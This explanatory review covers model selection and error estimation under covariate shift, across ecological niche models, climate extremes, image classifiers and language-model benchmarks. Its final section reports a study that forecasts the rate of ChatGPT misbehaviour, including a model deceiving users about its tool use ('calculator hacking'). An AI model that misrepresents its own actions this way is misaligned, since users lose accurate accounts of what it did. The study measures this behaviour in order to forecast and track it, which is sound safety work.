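An ecological niche model relates the places where people have found a species to the climate there. Biologists use it to predict where an invasive species could spread or how a species' range will change as the climate warms. Both uses need predictions for places or periods that had no records in the training data.

Maxent, a popular program, compares the climate at recorded sites with that at thousands of background points and gives each map cell a suitability score. Users can choose which curve shapes the model may contain and how heavily to penalize large coefficients. Some choose these settings with AICc, taking the number of nonzero coefficients as k. Others use accuracy on held-out records.

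Galante, Alade and colleagues (2018), in *The challenge of modeling niches and distributions for data-poor species*, compared the two approaches for *Eliurus majori*, a forest rodent from Madagascar, using 68 combinations of settings. They left out one record at a time and looked for the settings that missed the fewest of these records, breaking ties by AUC, the probability that a recorded site scores higher than a random background point. They repeated the comparison after thinning the records to at least 10 km apart, because collectors had sampled some areas more heavily than others.

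| Records | Method of choosing settings | Coefficients | Share of Madagascar predicted suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | AICc | 6 | 8.4% |
| All 23 | Held-out records | 14 | 5.0% |
| All 23 | Program defaults | 17 | 4.7% |
| Thinned to 13 | AICc | 2 | 10.9% |
| Thinned to 13 | Held-out records | 3 | 11.4% |
| Thinned to 13 | Program defaults | 8 | 9.2% |

With all 23 records, AICc selected a much simpler model than testing on held-out records did. Both models missed 13% of the held-out records, compared with 26% for the default model. Thinning the records almost removed the difference between the two selected models. A likely reason is that, without thinning, a held-out record in a cluster has close neighbours in the training data, so a model that follows the clusters closely predicts it well. *Comparing species-specific tuning versus AICC to select optimally complex ecological niche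 models* (Galante, Boria and Anderson, 2013), a conference abstract on a Malagasy tenrec, reports that the two methods chose nearly the same settings, also with thinned records.

The AICc result also follows largely from the small sample. With 23 records, the AICc penalty is about 17 for 6 coefficients and 80 for 14, so the larger model would need a log-likelihood nearly 32 higher to have the lower AICc. This penalty comes from the theory of linear regression, and Galante and colleagues acknowledge that AICc does not strictly apply to Maxent.

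Galante and colleagues had no test region, so they judged the maps against the species' known elevation range of 875 to 2,500 meters. With all the records, the model chosen by AICc predicted suitable habitat from 171 meters upwards, and the more complex model chosen on held-out data predicted it from 454 meters. The more complex model was therefore more plausible on this measure. They nevertheless suggest that AICc may be less sensitive to uneven sampling, and they recommend using both methods.

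Velasco and González-Salazar argued in 2019 that AIC should not be used to test the accuracy of geographical predictions. The theory supports them because AICc only compares models with each other, so the best of 68 poor maps would still rank first, and because its penalty is meant for new records collected in the same way from the same region.

According to *Predicting the distributions of predator (snow leopard) and prey (blue sheep)*, a comparison by Warren and Seifert found that AICc outperformed selection by AUC. The snow leopard study used AICc to choose its own models of the two species in the Himalaya under climate change. *Pliocene Forest Fragmentation Shaped Speciation in Tropical Asia's Giant Squirrels (Ratufa)* also selected models by AICc, then applied them to past climates. Cobos and colleagues (2019) first discard models that predict held-out records no better than chance,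 then those that miss too many of those records, and use AICc to choose among the rest.

### Predicting on another continent

Random hold-out and AICc both rely on records from the training region. Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, tested how well such records can be used to judge accuracy elsewhere. Matsui used Maxent to make 56 predictions for three invasive plants. Each prediction was for a continent that had supplied no training data. Four-fold random cross-validation gave every model an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89, which biologists usually consider good. On the target continents, the AUC ranged from 0.53, hardly better than chance, to 0.95.

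The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.12 and not statistically significant, so random hold-out got both the size and the ranking wrong. With the Boyce index, which measures whether records become more frequent as predicted suitability rises, the correlation was −0.07. Matsui did not test AICc, but it uses the same records, so there is little reason to expect a better ranking from it.

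Unfamiliar climates do not fully explain the failures. For two of the three plants, predictions were no worse on continents where more of the climate was outside the training range, yet AUC for these plants still varied from 0.53 to 0.94. Perhaps the relation between climate and recorded presence differs between continents, for example because the plants face different competitors or because people record them differently. If so, no correction for covariate shift would help.

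Matsui also examined whether a test on one continent predicts success on another. Across 36 pairs of scores, each from one model tested on two continents, the reported correlation was 0.63 for AUC and 0.43 for the Boyce index. A new score, defined as the correlation between the model's map and the map from a second model fitted to the test continent, had a correlation of 0.83 across the pairs.

These figures exaggerate the agreement, because Matsui correlated the higher score in each pair with the lower one. Sorting pairs of independent, normally distributed scores this way produces a correlation of about 0.47. For normal scores, the three reported figures correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.2, 0 and 0.6. A test on another continent therefore seems clearly useful only with the new score, which requires enough records on that continent to fit a second model. Even with this score,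 9 of the 24 models that reached 0.7 on one continent fell below it on the other.

In *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) invented 16 species and placed them in the real climates of Eurasia, which kept each species' relation to climate constant. They divided the continent into six regions, fitted 11 kinds of model in one region and tested them in the other five. Accuracy fell as the test climates became less like the training climates, and no method recovered a species' full climate range from one region. Qiao and colleagues recommend measuring how similar a new region's climate is to the training climate before applying a model there.

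A model can also predict records well without having found the true relation between habitat and suitability. In the simulations of *Evaluating presence only species distribution models*, accuracy on held-out records showed whether a model had found that relation only if the model was simple and similar in structure to the true relation, or if the held-out records came from separate areas. Even then, accuracy was of little use for choosing the model closest to the true relation.

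### Extreme desert temperatures

*Model selection in extreme value regression* (Leach, Ewans and Jonathan, 2026) estimates how the 100-year return value of temperature, which a year's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding, will change between 2025 and 2125. It uses output from five climate models for five desert regions and the United Kingdom, under three emissions scenarios. The output ends in 2100, so the forecast extrapolates 25 years beyond the data.

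Leach and colleagues described the yearly maxima by a distribution with a location, a scale and a shape. Each of these could stay constant or change over time linearly or quadratically, and the location could also level off, which gave 11 candidate models. To compare the criteria, they simulated 100 data sets from each model and measured the error in the predicted change. BIC did best and AIC somewhat worse. DIC and WAIC, two Bayesian relatives of AIC that derive the penalty from the spread of the posterior, did considerably worse.

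BIC succeeded even though it usually did not select the true model. With 258 observations its penalty is about 5.6 per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC. When the location, scale and shape all followed quadratic curves, a version of BIC chose straight lines for the location and scale and a constant shape in 94% of data sets. Simple models have an advantage because a quadratic term counts 1.67 times as much in 2125 as in 2100 and is poorly estimated from 86 years of data. The error measure also includes the spread of each model's posterior predictions, which tends to be wider for complex models.

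This caution can also hide real changes. When the true location rose linearly, BIC chose a model with no trend in 68% of data sets and so predicted no change. Leach and colleagues then applied BIC to the climate output. For the coldest temperatures in Iran's Dasht-e Lut desert, BIC chose a constant model for one climate model's output, giving a predicted change of zero under every scenario. This may be another missed trend.

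For the straight-line process, averaging the candidates with weights chosen by cross-validation gave an error of 3.98, compared with 3.06 for the model chosen by BIC, but averaging helped in van Ommen's simulations.

In the simulations, every trend kept the same form after 2100. Leach and colleagues judged the criteria only on simulated data. They could also have fitted the models to the climate output up to 2075 and tested them on 2076 to 2100.

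### Folds that imitate the shift

Ordinary cross-validation assigns points to folds at random, so a held-out point usually has close neighbours in the training data. Blocked cross-validation instead holds out whole regions, periods or groups, as Xu and Tibshirani did with states, so each fold simulates prediction for a new region or group. The blocks should be larger than the distance over which outcomes are correlated, or points near a block's edge will still have informative neighbours in the training data.

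The main objection to blocking is that it can overstate the error when the target resembles the training region. The line and the quadratic fitted to 11 inputs between 0 and 1 illustrate this. Suppose the true function is a line and the three blocks are the inputs from 0 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.7 to 1. The table compares the average estimates with the true errors.

| | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
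| Leave-one-out estimate | 1.23σ² | 1.46σ² |
| Blocked estimate | 1.96σ² | 9.91σ² |
| True error, new inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.17σ² | 1.23σ² |
| True error at x = 2 | 3.14σ² | 57.0σ² |

For the quadratic, the blocked estimate is eight times the true error within the training range but about a sixth of the error at x = 2. Blocking makes the test harder by a fixed amount, which may not match how much harder it is to predict at the target inputs.

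Blocked cross-validation can also distort the ranking of models, because each fit loses the data at one end or in the middle. If the truth is a quadratic, the quadratic model predicts better than a line once the size of the bend, γ²S/σ², exceeds 1, but blocked cross-validation gives it the better average score only above 9.7. With a bend of 5, the method would select the line, whose expected squared distance from the truth at x = 2 is 272σ², compared with 56σ² for the quadratic. However, blocking can reveal that a model's trend does not continue across a gap, which random folds rarely can.

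Leave-future-out cross-validation imitates a forecast. The analyst fits the model to the first part of a series, predicts the outcome a fixed number of steps ahead, adds the next observation to the training data and repeats. The number of steps should match the intended forecast. For a forecast 25 years ahead from the climate output, the first fit might use 2015 to 2044 to predict 2069, and the last might use 2015 to 2075 to predict 2100. The early fits use less data than the final model, which tends to make the estimate of prediction error too high. If the trend changes after the data end, the estimate can be far too low. The test on skull length at age 14 is a single fold of this kind.

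Distance-matched cross-validation is designed to address the objection to blocking. The analyst measures the distance from each target point to its nearest training point, then chooses the folds, or drops training points close to each held-out point, until the distances between held-out points and their nearest remaining training points have a similar distribution. The result is close to ordinary cross-validation when the targets lie among the training points, and the folds resemble blocks when the targets lie farther away. The method needs the locations of the targets but no outcomes there, so an analyst could use it for the Meuse grid, which has no lead measurements. The distance can also be measured in climate or another input instead of on a map.

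Matching works only for distances that occur within the training data. The target x = 2 is 1 unit from the nearest training input. To hold out a point that far from the others, the analyst would have to predict x = 1 from x = 0 alone, or the reverse, and a single point does not determine a line.

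## Experiments on neural networks tested on shifted images

A neural network can have more parameters than training examples, and training can continue until the network fits every example. The theory behind AIC then fails even if the inputs do not shift. Researchers have therefore tested experimentally which quantities predict a network's performance on unfamiliar inputs. Image classifiers suit this purpose because blurring a photograph or adding noise rarely changes what it shows, so the labels of the altered images are known.

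### Degrees of freedom when a model fits every point

A model's degrees of freedom are the sum of the covariances in Efron's identity, divided by the noise variance. For least squares with p coefficients they equal p, which is why AIC can count parameters. Every model that passes through all n of its training points has an optimism of 2σ², and so has n degrees of freedom. A smooth curve and a wildly oscillating one through the same 100 points both have 100 degrees of freedom, however well either predicts.

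Patil and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 observations and between 1 and 300 regressors. Beyond 100 regressors, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and they use the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The error on fresh inputs peaks when the number of regressors is close to the number of observations and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The best model has more than 100 regressors. Once there are more than 100 regressors, the classical degrees of freedom stay at 100, while AIC's penalty keeps growing by 2 per coefficient.

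Their alternative compares a model's optimism on fresh inputs with that of least squares. For a correct least-squares model with d normally distributed regressors, this optimism is the RCp penalty, which can also be written as

σ²[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

The new degrees of freedom of any model are the value of d at which this formula equals the model's own optimism. If u is that optimism divided by σ², the solution for large n is

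d/n = 1 + u/2 − √(1 + u²/4)

A model that fits every training point has zero training error, so u is its error on fresh inputs in units of σ². The model has 0.8n degrees of freedom if that error is 4.8σ², 0.5n if it is 1.5σ², and 0.38n if it is σ², the lowest error possible. The measure therefore distinguishes exact fits that predict well from those that predict poorly.

Patil and colleagues also split the degrees of freedom into parts due to variance, bias and covariate shift. They compute d in four settings, using either the real outcomes or pure noise, and either fresh training-type inputs or shifted ones. The value for pure noise without a shift is the variance part. The part due to the shift is

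½[d(real, shifted) − d(real, unshifted)] + ½[d(noise, shifted) − d(noise, unshifted)]

and the part due to bias swaps the roles of outcomes and inputs. The three parts add up to the value for real outcomes and shifted inputs. In a simulation with 200 observations, 100 regressors and a linear truth, they tuned three methods to have the lowest target error. Nearest-neighbour prediction had the smallest variance part, ridge regression the smallest bias part, and random forests, which average many decision trees, the smallest shift part.

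This measure cannot replace AIC's penalty, because AIC uses a model's complexity to estimate its error, while Patil and colleagues use an estimate of the error, for example from cross-validation, to calculate the complexity. Calculating the part due to shift also requires the target error, which is unknown in practice. Their main experiments include no neural networks. In *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, Luo and Zhu (2025) computed a scaled optimism for small networks and found that it behaved differently from that of kernel regression, a common theoretical stand-in for wide networks. Formulas for optimism in simpler models may therefore not carry over to neural networks.

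### A benchmark with corrupted photographs

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, by Sora Nakai and colleagues, tests the information criteria on neural networks. The training data come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The benchmark covers 12,975 trained networks of three types: a three-layer convolutional network (SimpleCNN), a 32-layer network with shortcut connections between layers (ResNetV2-32), and Network in Network (NiN), which adds small networks inside its layers. The networks differ in their training settings, including the learning rate, the optimizer and the weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The NiN networks also differ in depth and width.

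The researchers computed 40 measures for each network from its training data. Three are the penalties of AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC. WAIC needs a spread of parameter values, which the researchers produced with dropout or random noise in the weights. The other measures include sharpness (the rise in training loss after a small change in the weights) and calibration error (the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy).

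The experiments aimed to predict the optimism of the training accuracy, rather than of the training loss. This optimism is the network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on test images. The test images were the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, corrupted versions of it (CIFAR-10-C), and sequences of progressively perturbed versions (CIFAR-10-P).

The score compares networks in groups whose members differ in only one setting. It is the share of pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, averaged over all groups. Without ties, a score of 0.2 means that the measure orders 60% of pairs correctly on average.

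| Penalty | Network | Clean test | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | SimpleCNN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIC | ResNetV2-32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIC | NiN | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Takeuchi | SimpleCNN | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Takeuchi | ResNetV2-32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Takeuchi | NiN | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| WAIC | SimpleCNN | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| WAIC | ResNetV2-32 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
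| WAIC | NiN | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

AIC's penalty scores exactly zero for two of the network types because all networks of one type have the same number of parameters. For NiN, where size varies, the score is negative, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The benchmark omits AIC's other term, the training log-likelihood. With that term included, AIC would rank networks of equal size by training loss alone, and would select the smallest among networks of different sizes that fit their data almost perfectly. With 40,000 training images and an average loss of at most 0.01, −2 log L is at most 800, so 400 extra parameters outweigh any possible improvement in fit.

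The Takeuchi and WAIC penalties predicted the shifted gaps better than the clean ones in nearly every case. The shifted gap also includes the ordinary gap between training and clean test images, so this does not mean that the penalties measure sensitivity to the shift. A stricter comparison uses only the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images, for which the Takeuchi penalty scored 0.36 on NiN, 0.06 on SimpleCNN and −0.09 on ResNetV2-32.

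The result also depends on which training setting varies. Averaged over the three network types, the Takeuchi penalty scored −0.23 on the clean gap and 0.19 on the corrupted gap among networks that differed only in weight decay. Among those that differed only in learning rate, it scored 0.32 on the clean gap and 0.20 on the corrupted gap. A penalty's score can therefore change sign for the same networks when the test images change. Sharpness was more consistent. Its basic version averaged 0.13 on the clean gap, 0.19 on the corrupted gap and 0.29 on the perturbed gap.

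### Choosing one network

A weakly correlated measure can still lead to a good choice, so the benchmark also tests selection. It uses each measure to pick one network from a set of the same type, without the shifted images. The regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest shifted gap in the set and 1 if it has the largest. The main analysis covers 26 sets and includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A second analysis without that limit covers 28 sets.

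| Network chosen for | Mean regret, training loss at most 0.01 | Mean regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Low sharpness, scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Low sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Low Takeuchi penalty | 0.175 | 0.144 |
| High accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Low training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Low WAIC penalty | 0.200 | 0.189 |
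| Low calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Low AIC penalty | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Low loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.370 |

In the main analysis, the Takeuchi penalty does about as well as accuracy on held-out clean images, which is much easier to compute. The leading measures are also hard to tell apart. The 95% intervals for the best measure (0.084 to 0.188) and clean accuracy (0.111 to 0.255) overlap, and both treat the 26 sets as independent although many share the same trained networks. For ResNetV2-32, the three information-criterion penalties had an average regret of 0.332, hardly better than 0.364 for a random choice. The ranking of the measures also changed with the strength of the corruption, and none of the five best at the mildest level were among the five best at the next level.

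In the main analysis, choosing models by their loss on clean validation images did worse than choosing at random, while choosing by accuracy on the same images did well. A network can grow more confident in its mistakes, which raises its loss, without making more of them. AIC estimates a log-likelihood, which is a loss, but the benchmark scores models on accuracy, so a criterion could estimate the shifted loss perfectly and still do badly here.

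Nakai and colleagues warn that a network with a small gap between its accuracy on training images and on corrupted images can still be inaccurate. A network that classifies 60% of its training images and 55% of the corrupted images correctly has a gap of 5 points. Another that classifies 100% and 75% correctly has a gap of 25 points, but it is the better choice because it is more accurate on the corrupted images.

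The warning matters much less in the main analysis than in the second. A network that misclassifies an image gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. An average training loss of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1.4% of training images are misclassified. All the networks in the main analysis get nearly every training image right, and the one with the smallest gap has an accuracy on shifted images within 1.4 points of the highest.

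Without the limit on training loss, the comparison includes poorly trained networks, which often have small gaps because they have learned little. This probably explains why the regret of clean accuracy rises from 0.178 to 0.300 while that of scaled sharpness falls from 0.132 to 0.071. Scaled sharpness is low for a network whose weights have barely moved from their starting values, so it tends to favour these networks.

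The benchmark covers small convolutional networks and artificial corruptions, and its results may not hold for transformers, larger data sets or natural changes in the images.

### Validation images from the source or the target

Most people who train networks choose between them with held-out data instead of a penalty. Research on domain generalization shows how much the source of those data matters. Researchers in this field train a network on several related data sets, called domains, and test it on another that it has never seen. One benchmark has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and each style is used in turn as the test domain.

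*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares 14 training methods on seven such benchmarks, and three ways of choosing their settings. Source validation uses held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out a whole training domain at a time, as blocked cross-validation does with regions. Target validation uses labelled images from the test domain, which a real user would not have. The table gives the test accuracy of ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all the training images.

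| Benchmark | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| Animals in camera traps | 46.1% | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| Average of all seven | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |

On average, source validation scored about two points lower than target validation. The gap was seven points for the camera traps, where each domain is a different location. Leaving out whole domains did worst, even though it imitates the shift more closely. One likely reason is that each trial network learns from fewer domains than the final one, so the best settings for the trial may not be best for the final network. Blocked folds had a similar effect on the line and the quadratic, favouring models that suit smaller data sets.

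The way settings are chosen can also decide which method looks better. In the coloured-digits benchmark, colour predicts the label well in two domains, and the relation is reversed in the third. Invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. It reached 67.7% accuracy with target validation, ten points more than ordinary training. With source validation its accuracy fell to 52.0% and the advantage almost vanished, because settings that ignore colour score worse on held-out images from domains where colour is useful. When all methods were tuned the same way, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over the seven benchmarks.

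With coloured digits, the label depends on colour differently in each domain, so the change between domains is not covariate shift. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied the choice of settings under pure covariate shift. Their model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs are normally distributed, the true function is linear, and the shift changes the covariance of the inputs. They calculated the exact error in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion.

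When the analyst tunes the ridge penalty on the shifted inputs, the error on those inputs never rises as the network gets wider. Tuning on inputs from the training distribution instead leaves a double-descent peak in that error. With infinitely many hidden units, however, the best ridge penalty is the same for every shift, so tuning on the training distribution would give the right penalty, at least in this simple model.

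A compromise is to choose a measure using labelled images from a shift other than the target. The CIFAR-10 benchmark tests this by using results on the corrupted images to choose a measure for the perturbed images, and vice versa. The chosen measures did better than random choice but no better than measures chosen on clean images, even though the corrupted and perturbed images both involved Gaussian noise. The method also worked less well for ResNetV2-32.

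### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Source validation works well if the networks that do best on familiar images also do best on shifted ones. Early evidence suggested that this was common. According to Tripuraneni and colleagues, Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that a classifier that was 1.0 point more accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set tended to be 1.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of similar photographs. Miller and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) found close linear relations between accuracy on familiar and shifted images, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. These relations held for many kinds of classifier and several natural shifts, including satellite images from later years and camera traps in new places.

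Such a line preserves the ranking of the networks but not the size of their errors. If two networks score 90% and 95% on familiar images and the slope is 1.7, their accuracies on shifted images differ by 8.5 points and the better network still scores higher, though both could score far lower than on familiar images. XAIC, by contrast, can accurately estimate the target error of a correct model and still choose the wrong model.

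Tripuraneni and colleagues derived such a line in their model. Without a ridge penalty, and with more hidden units than training examples, the familiar and shifted errors of networks of different widths have an exact linear relation. Neither error rises as the network gets wider, so both rank the networks the same way. The relation stays approximately linear with a small ridge penalty, but it no longer holds when there are fewer hidden units than training examples. AIC's theory applies in that range, so this result gives no reason to expect a similar line for small regression models.

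Miller and colleagues had already found a weaker relation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones for some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which networks with higher familiar accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. A network can improve on familiar images by relying on a feature that is useful only there, such as the staining of tissue at one hospital. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because those studies compared only networks trained for high familiar accuracy, leaving out those that give up some of it for robustness.

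More recent work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark cannot show whether a method avoids misleading features if accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together, as they do on most popular benchmarks. The frequency of this pattern in published studies may therefore reflect the choice of benchmarks more than the shifts that users meet. The 2026 results on CIFAR-10 fit this narrower claim. Among networks that fit their training data, choosing by clean accuracy led to less than half the regret of choosing at random, but the chosen network still fell short of the best by 18% of the range between best and worst.

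### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A user often has images from the target but no labels for them. Importance weighting is the classical way to use such images, but it does not work for photographs. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were independent and normal, and a corruption raised the variance of each by only 10%, the effective sample size of 40,000 training images would be 0.008. Real pixels are correlated, which changes the figure, but a noisy photograph is still unlike any image in a clean training set, so the shift is closer to strong extrapolation than to weak.

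Most methods for images instead use the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class. If these probabilities were correct at the target inputs, the average confidence would equal the accuracy. But networks are often overconfident, and tend to be more so on corrupted images, so average confidence usually overestimates the accuracy.

Xu and Tibshirani applied their parametric bootstrap to CIFAR-10 and reported results comparable to those of the best existing methods for image classifiers. The bootstrap draws artificial labels from the network's fitted probabilities and refits the network to them. Without refitting, the estimated accuracy equals the network's average confidence. Refitting lowers the estimate by adding the errors that come from training on a different sample of labels. It does not correct the probabilities, so the estimate still depends on how accurate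 they are on the target images. Repeated refitting is also impractical for large networks.

Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which needs no refitting:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled validation images from the source.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those images exceeds. If the accuracy is 92%, choose the threshold that 92% of the images exceed.
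3. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target images above that threshold.

If 78% of the target images exceed the confidence threshold, ATC estimates that the network's accuracy is 78%. The share of images above the threshold has to match the share classified correctly, but they need not be the same images. Overconfidence therefore does no harm if it is the same on source and target images. In the ATC paper's experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The 2026 CIFAR-10 benchmark did not include ATC, so there is no direct comparison with the information criteria on those networks.

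Another method uses the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that where the networks' familiar and shifted accuracies lie on a line, their familiar and shifted agreement rates also lie on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. An analyst can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each network's shifted accuracy from its familiar accuracy. If the slope is positive, the estimates rank the networks exactly as their familiar accuracies do. In this simple form, the unlabelled images improve the estimated size of the error but cannot improve the ranking. ATC can change the ranking, because each network has its own threshold and its own distribution of confidence.

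Garg and colleagues also proved that, in general, estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for those data. A method can succeed only if it makes an assumption about the shift, stated or not. ATC assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them may be just as confident that a horse in a field is a cow, and its estimated accuracy would then stay high while its true accuracy fell.

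## Studies of deployed language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. An AIC computed for such a model would mean little, even though the model has the parameters, training data and likelihood needed to compute one. A base model has the same number of parameters as the chat assistant that further training turns it into, so the parameter count cannot distinguish them. The likelihood measures how well a model predicts the next word of its training text, while users care whether an answer is correct, useful and safe. Later stages of training often maximize a reward for good answers instead of the likelihood, so −2 log L no longer describes the fit.

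Deployment also violates the fixed-design assumption that a model is tested on new outcomes at its training inputs. For a language model, those outcomes would be new continuations of the same books and web pages, but users send their own requests.

Evaluators use benchmarks, which are sets of held-out questions with a rule for grading the answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. This resembles the distinction between in-sample error and error on fresh inputs. Real requests may come from yet another population. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose requests no existing benchmark matched. Its engineers built a test with the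 same mix of subject areas, numbers of available tools, dialogue stages and task lengths as the real traffic.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a tenth of the questions

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so researchers try to predict a model's full score from a few questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats this as a regression on the results of 30 earlier models on every question. Its method, mRMR++, picks questions whose results track the full score without duplicating each other, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of questions. A second method, anchor points, picks one question from each cluster of similar ones and weights it by the size of the cluster. A third, gp-IRT, combines such weights with a statistical model of question difficulty and language-model ability.

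The next table compares them on seven benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions. In the "similar" columns, the 30 earlier models span the same range of ability as the test models. In the "stronger" columns, the earlier models come from the bottom half of the ranking and the test models from the top 30%. The error is a root mean square in percentage points.

| Method | Error, similar | Error, stronger | Pairs misranked, similar | Pairs misranked, stronger |
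|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Average over random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The best method for similar models was among the worst for stronger ones, in both error size and ranking. The regression learned from weak models how the chosen questions relate to the full score, and it had to extrapolate that relation to stronger models. mRMR++ also favours questions of medium difficulty, which strong models may nearly all answer correctly. The plain average uses no earlier models, and because its questions are chosen at random, it is unbiased however strong the model is.

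Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only structured method to beat the plain average on stronger models, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. AIPW also starts from a random set of questions. It predicts the new model's result on every question from earlier models' results, and uses the predictions only to correct for the random set being easier or harder than the rest.

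Prediction error depends on how the new models differ from those used to fit the regression. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, the error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average. These families still fell within the range of ability that the regression had covered, whereas a developer's newest model often falls outside it.

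*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) traces the occasional large errors from random sets to some of them being easier or harder than the full benchmark by chance. Such a set raises or lowers all models' scores together, so their ranking may not change, but testing more models does not average the error away.

### Tests compared with real traffic

A full benchmark score may still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT would misbehave. They sampled real conversations with the previous version, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new version write the next reply. A grading model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader examined real conversations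 with the new version. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Testing on "challenging prompts", real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved, did so 54% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that these prompts were selected because older models failed on them, so a new model may do better on them without being better on ordinary requests.

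The replays were less successful at predicting the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. They beat it in only 3 of the other 9.

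The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This gave the inputs the right distribution, so any remaining gap came from differences between the replay system and the real one. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reweighting the conversations could not have corrected for them, because the model responded differently to the same conversation in the two systems.

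Estimates were also less accurate when the conversations were older. Those from replaying WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other companies simulate the users as well. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared simulated and real customers of the Brazilian bank Nubank. They used a grading model to score failures in 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations with each of four versions of a customer-service agent that customers had already used. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74.

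A comparison of only four versions is weak evidence, because a random ordering would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. They wrote 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. Weighting the 250 simulated conversations to match the real lengths would reduce the effective sample size to about 70. A simpler simulator without planned scenarios ranked the actually best version last.

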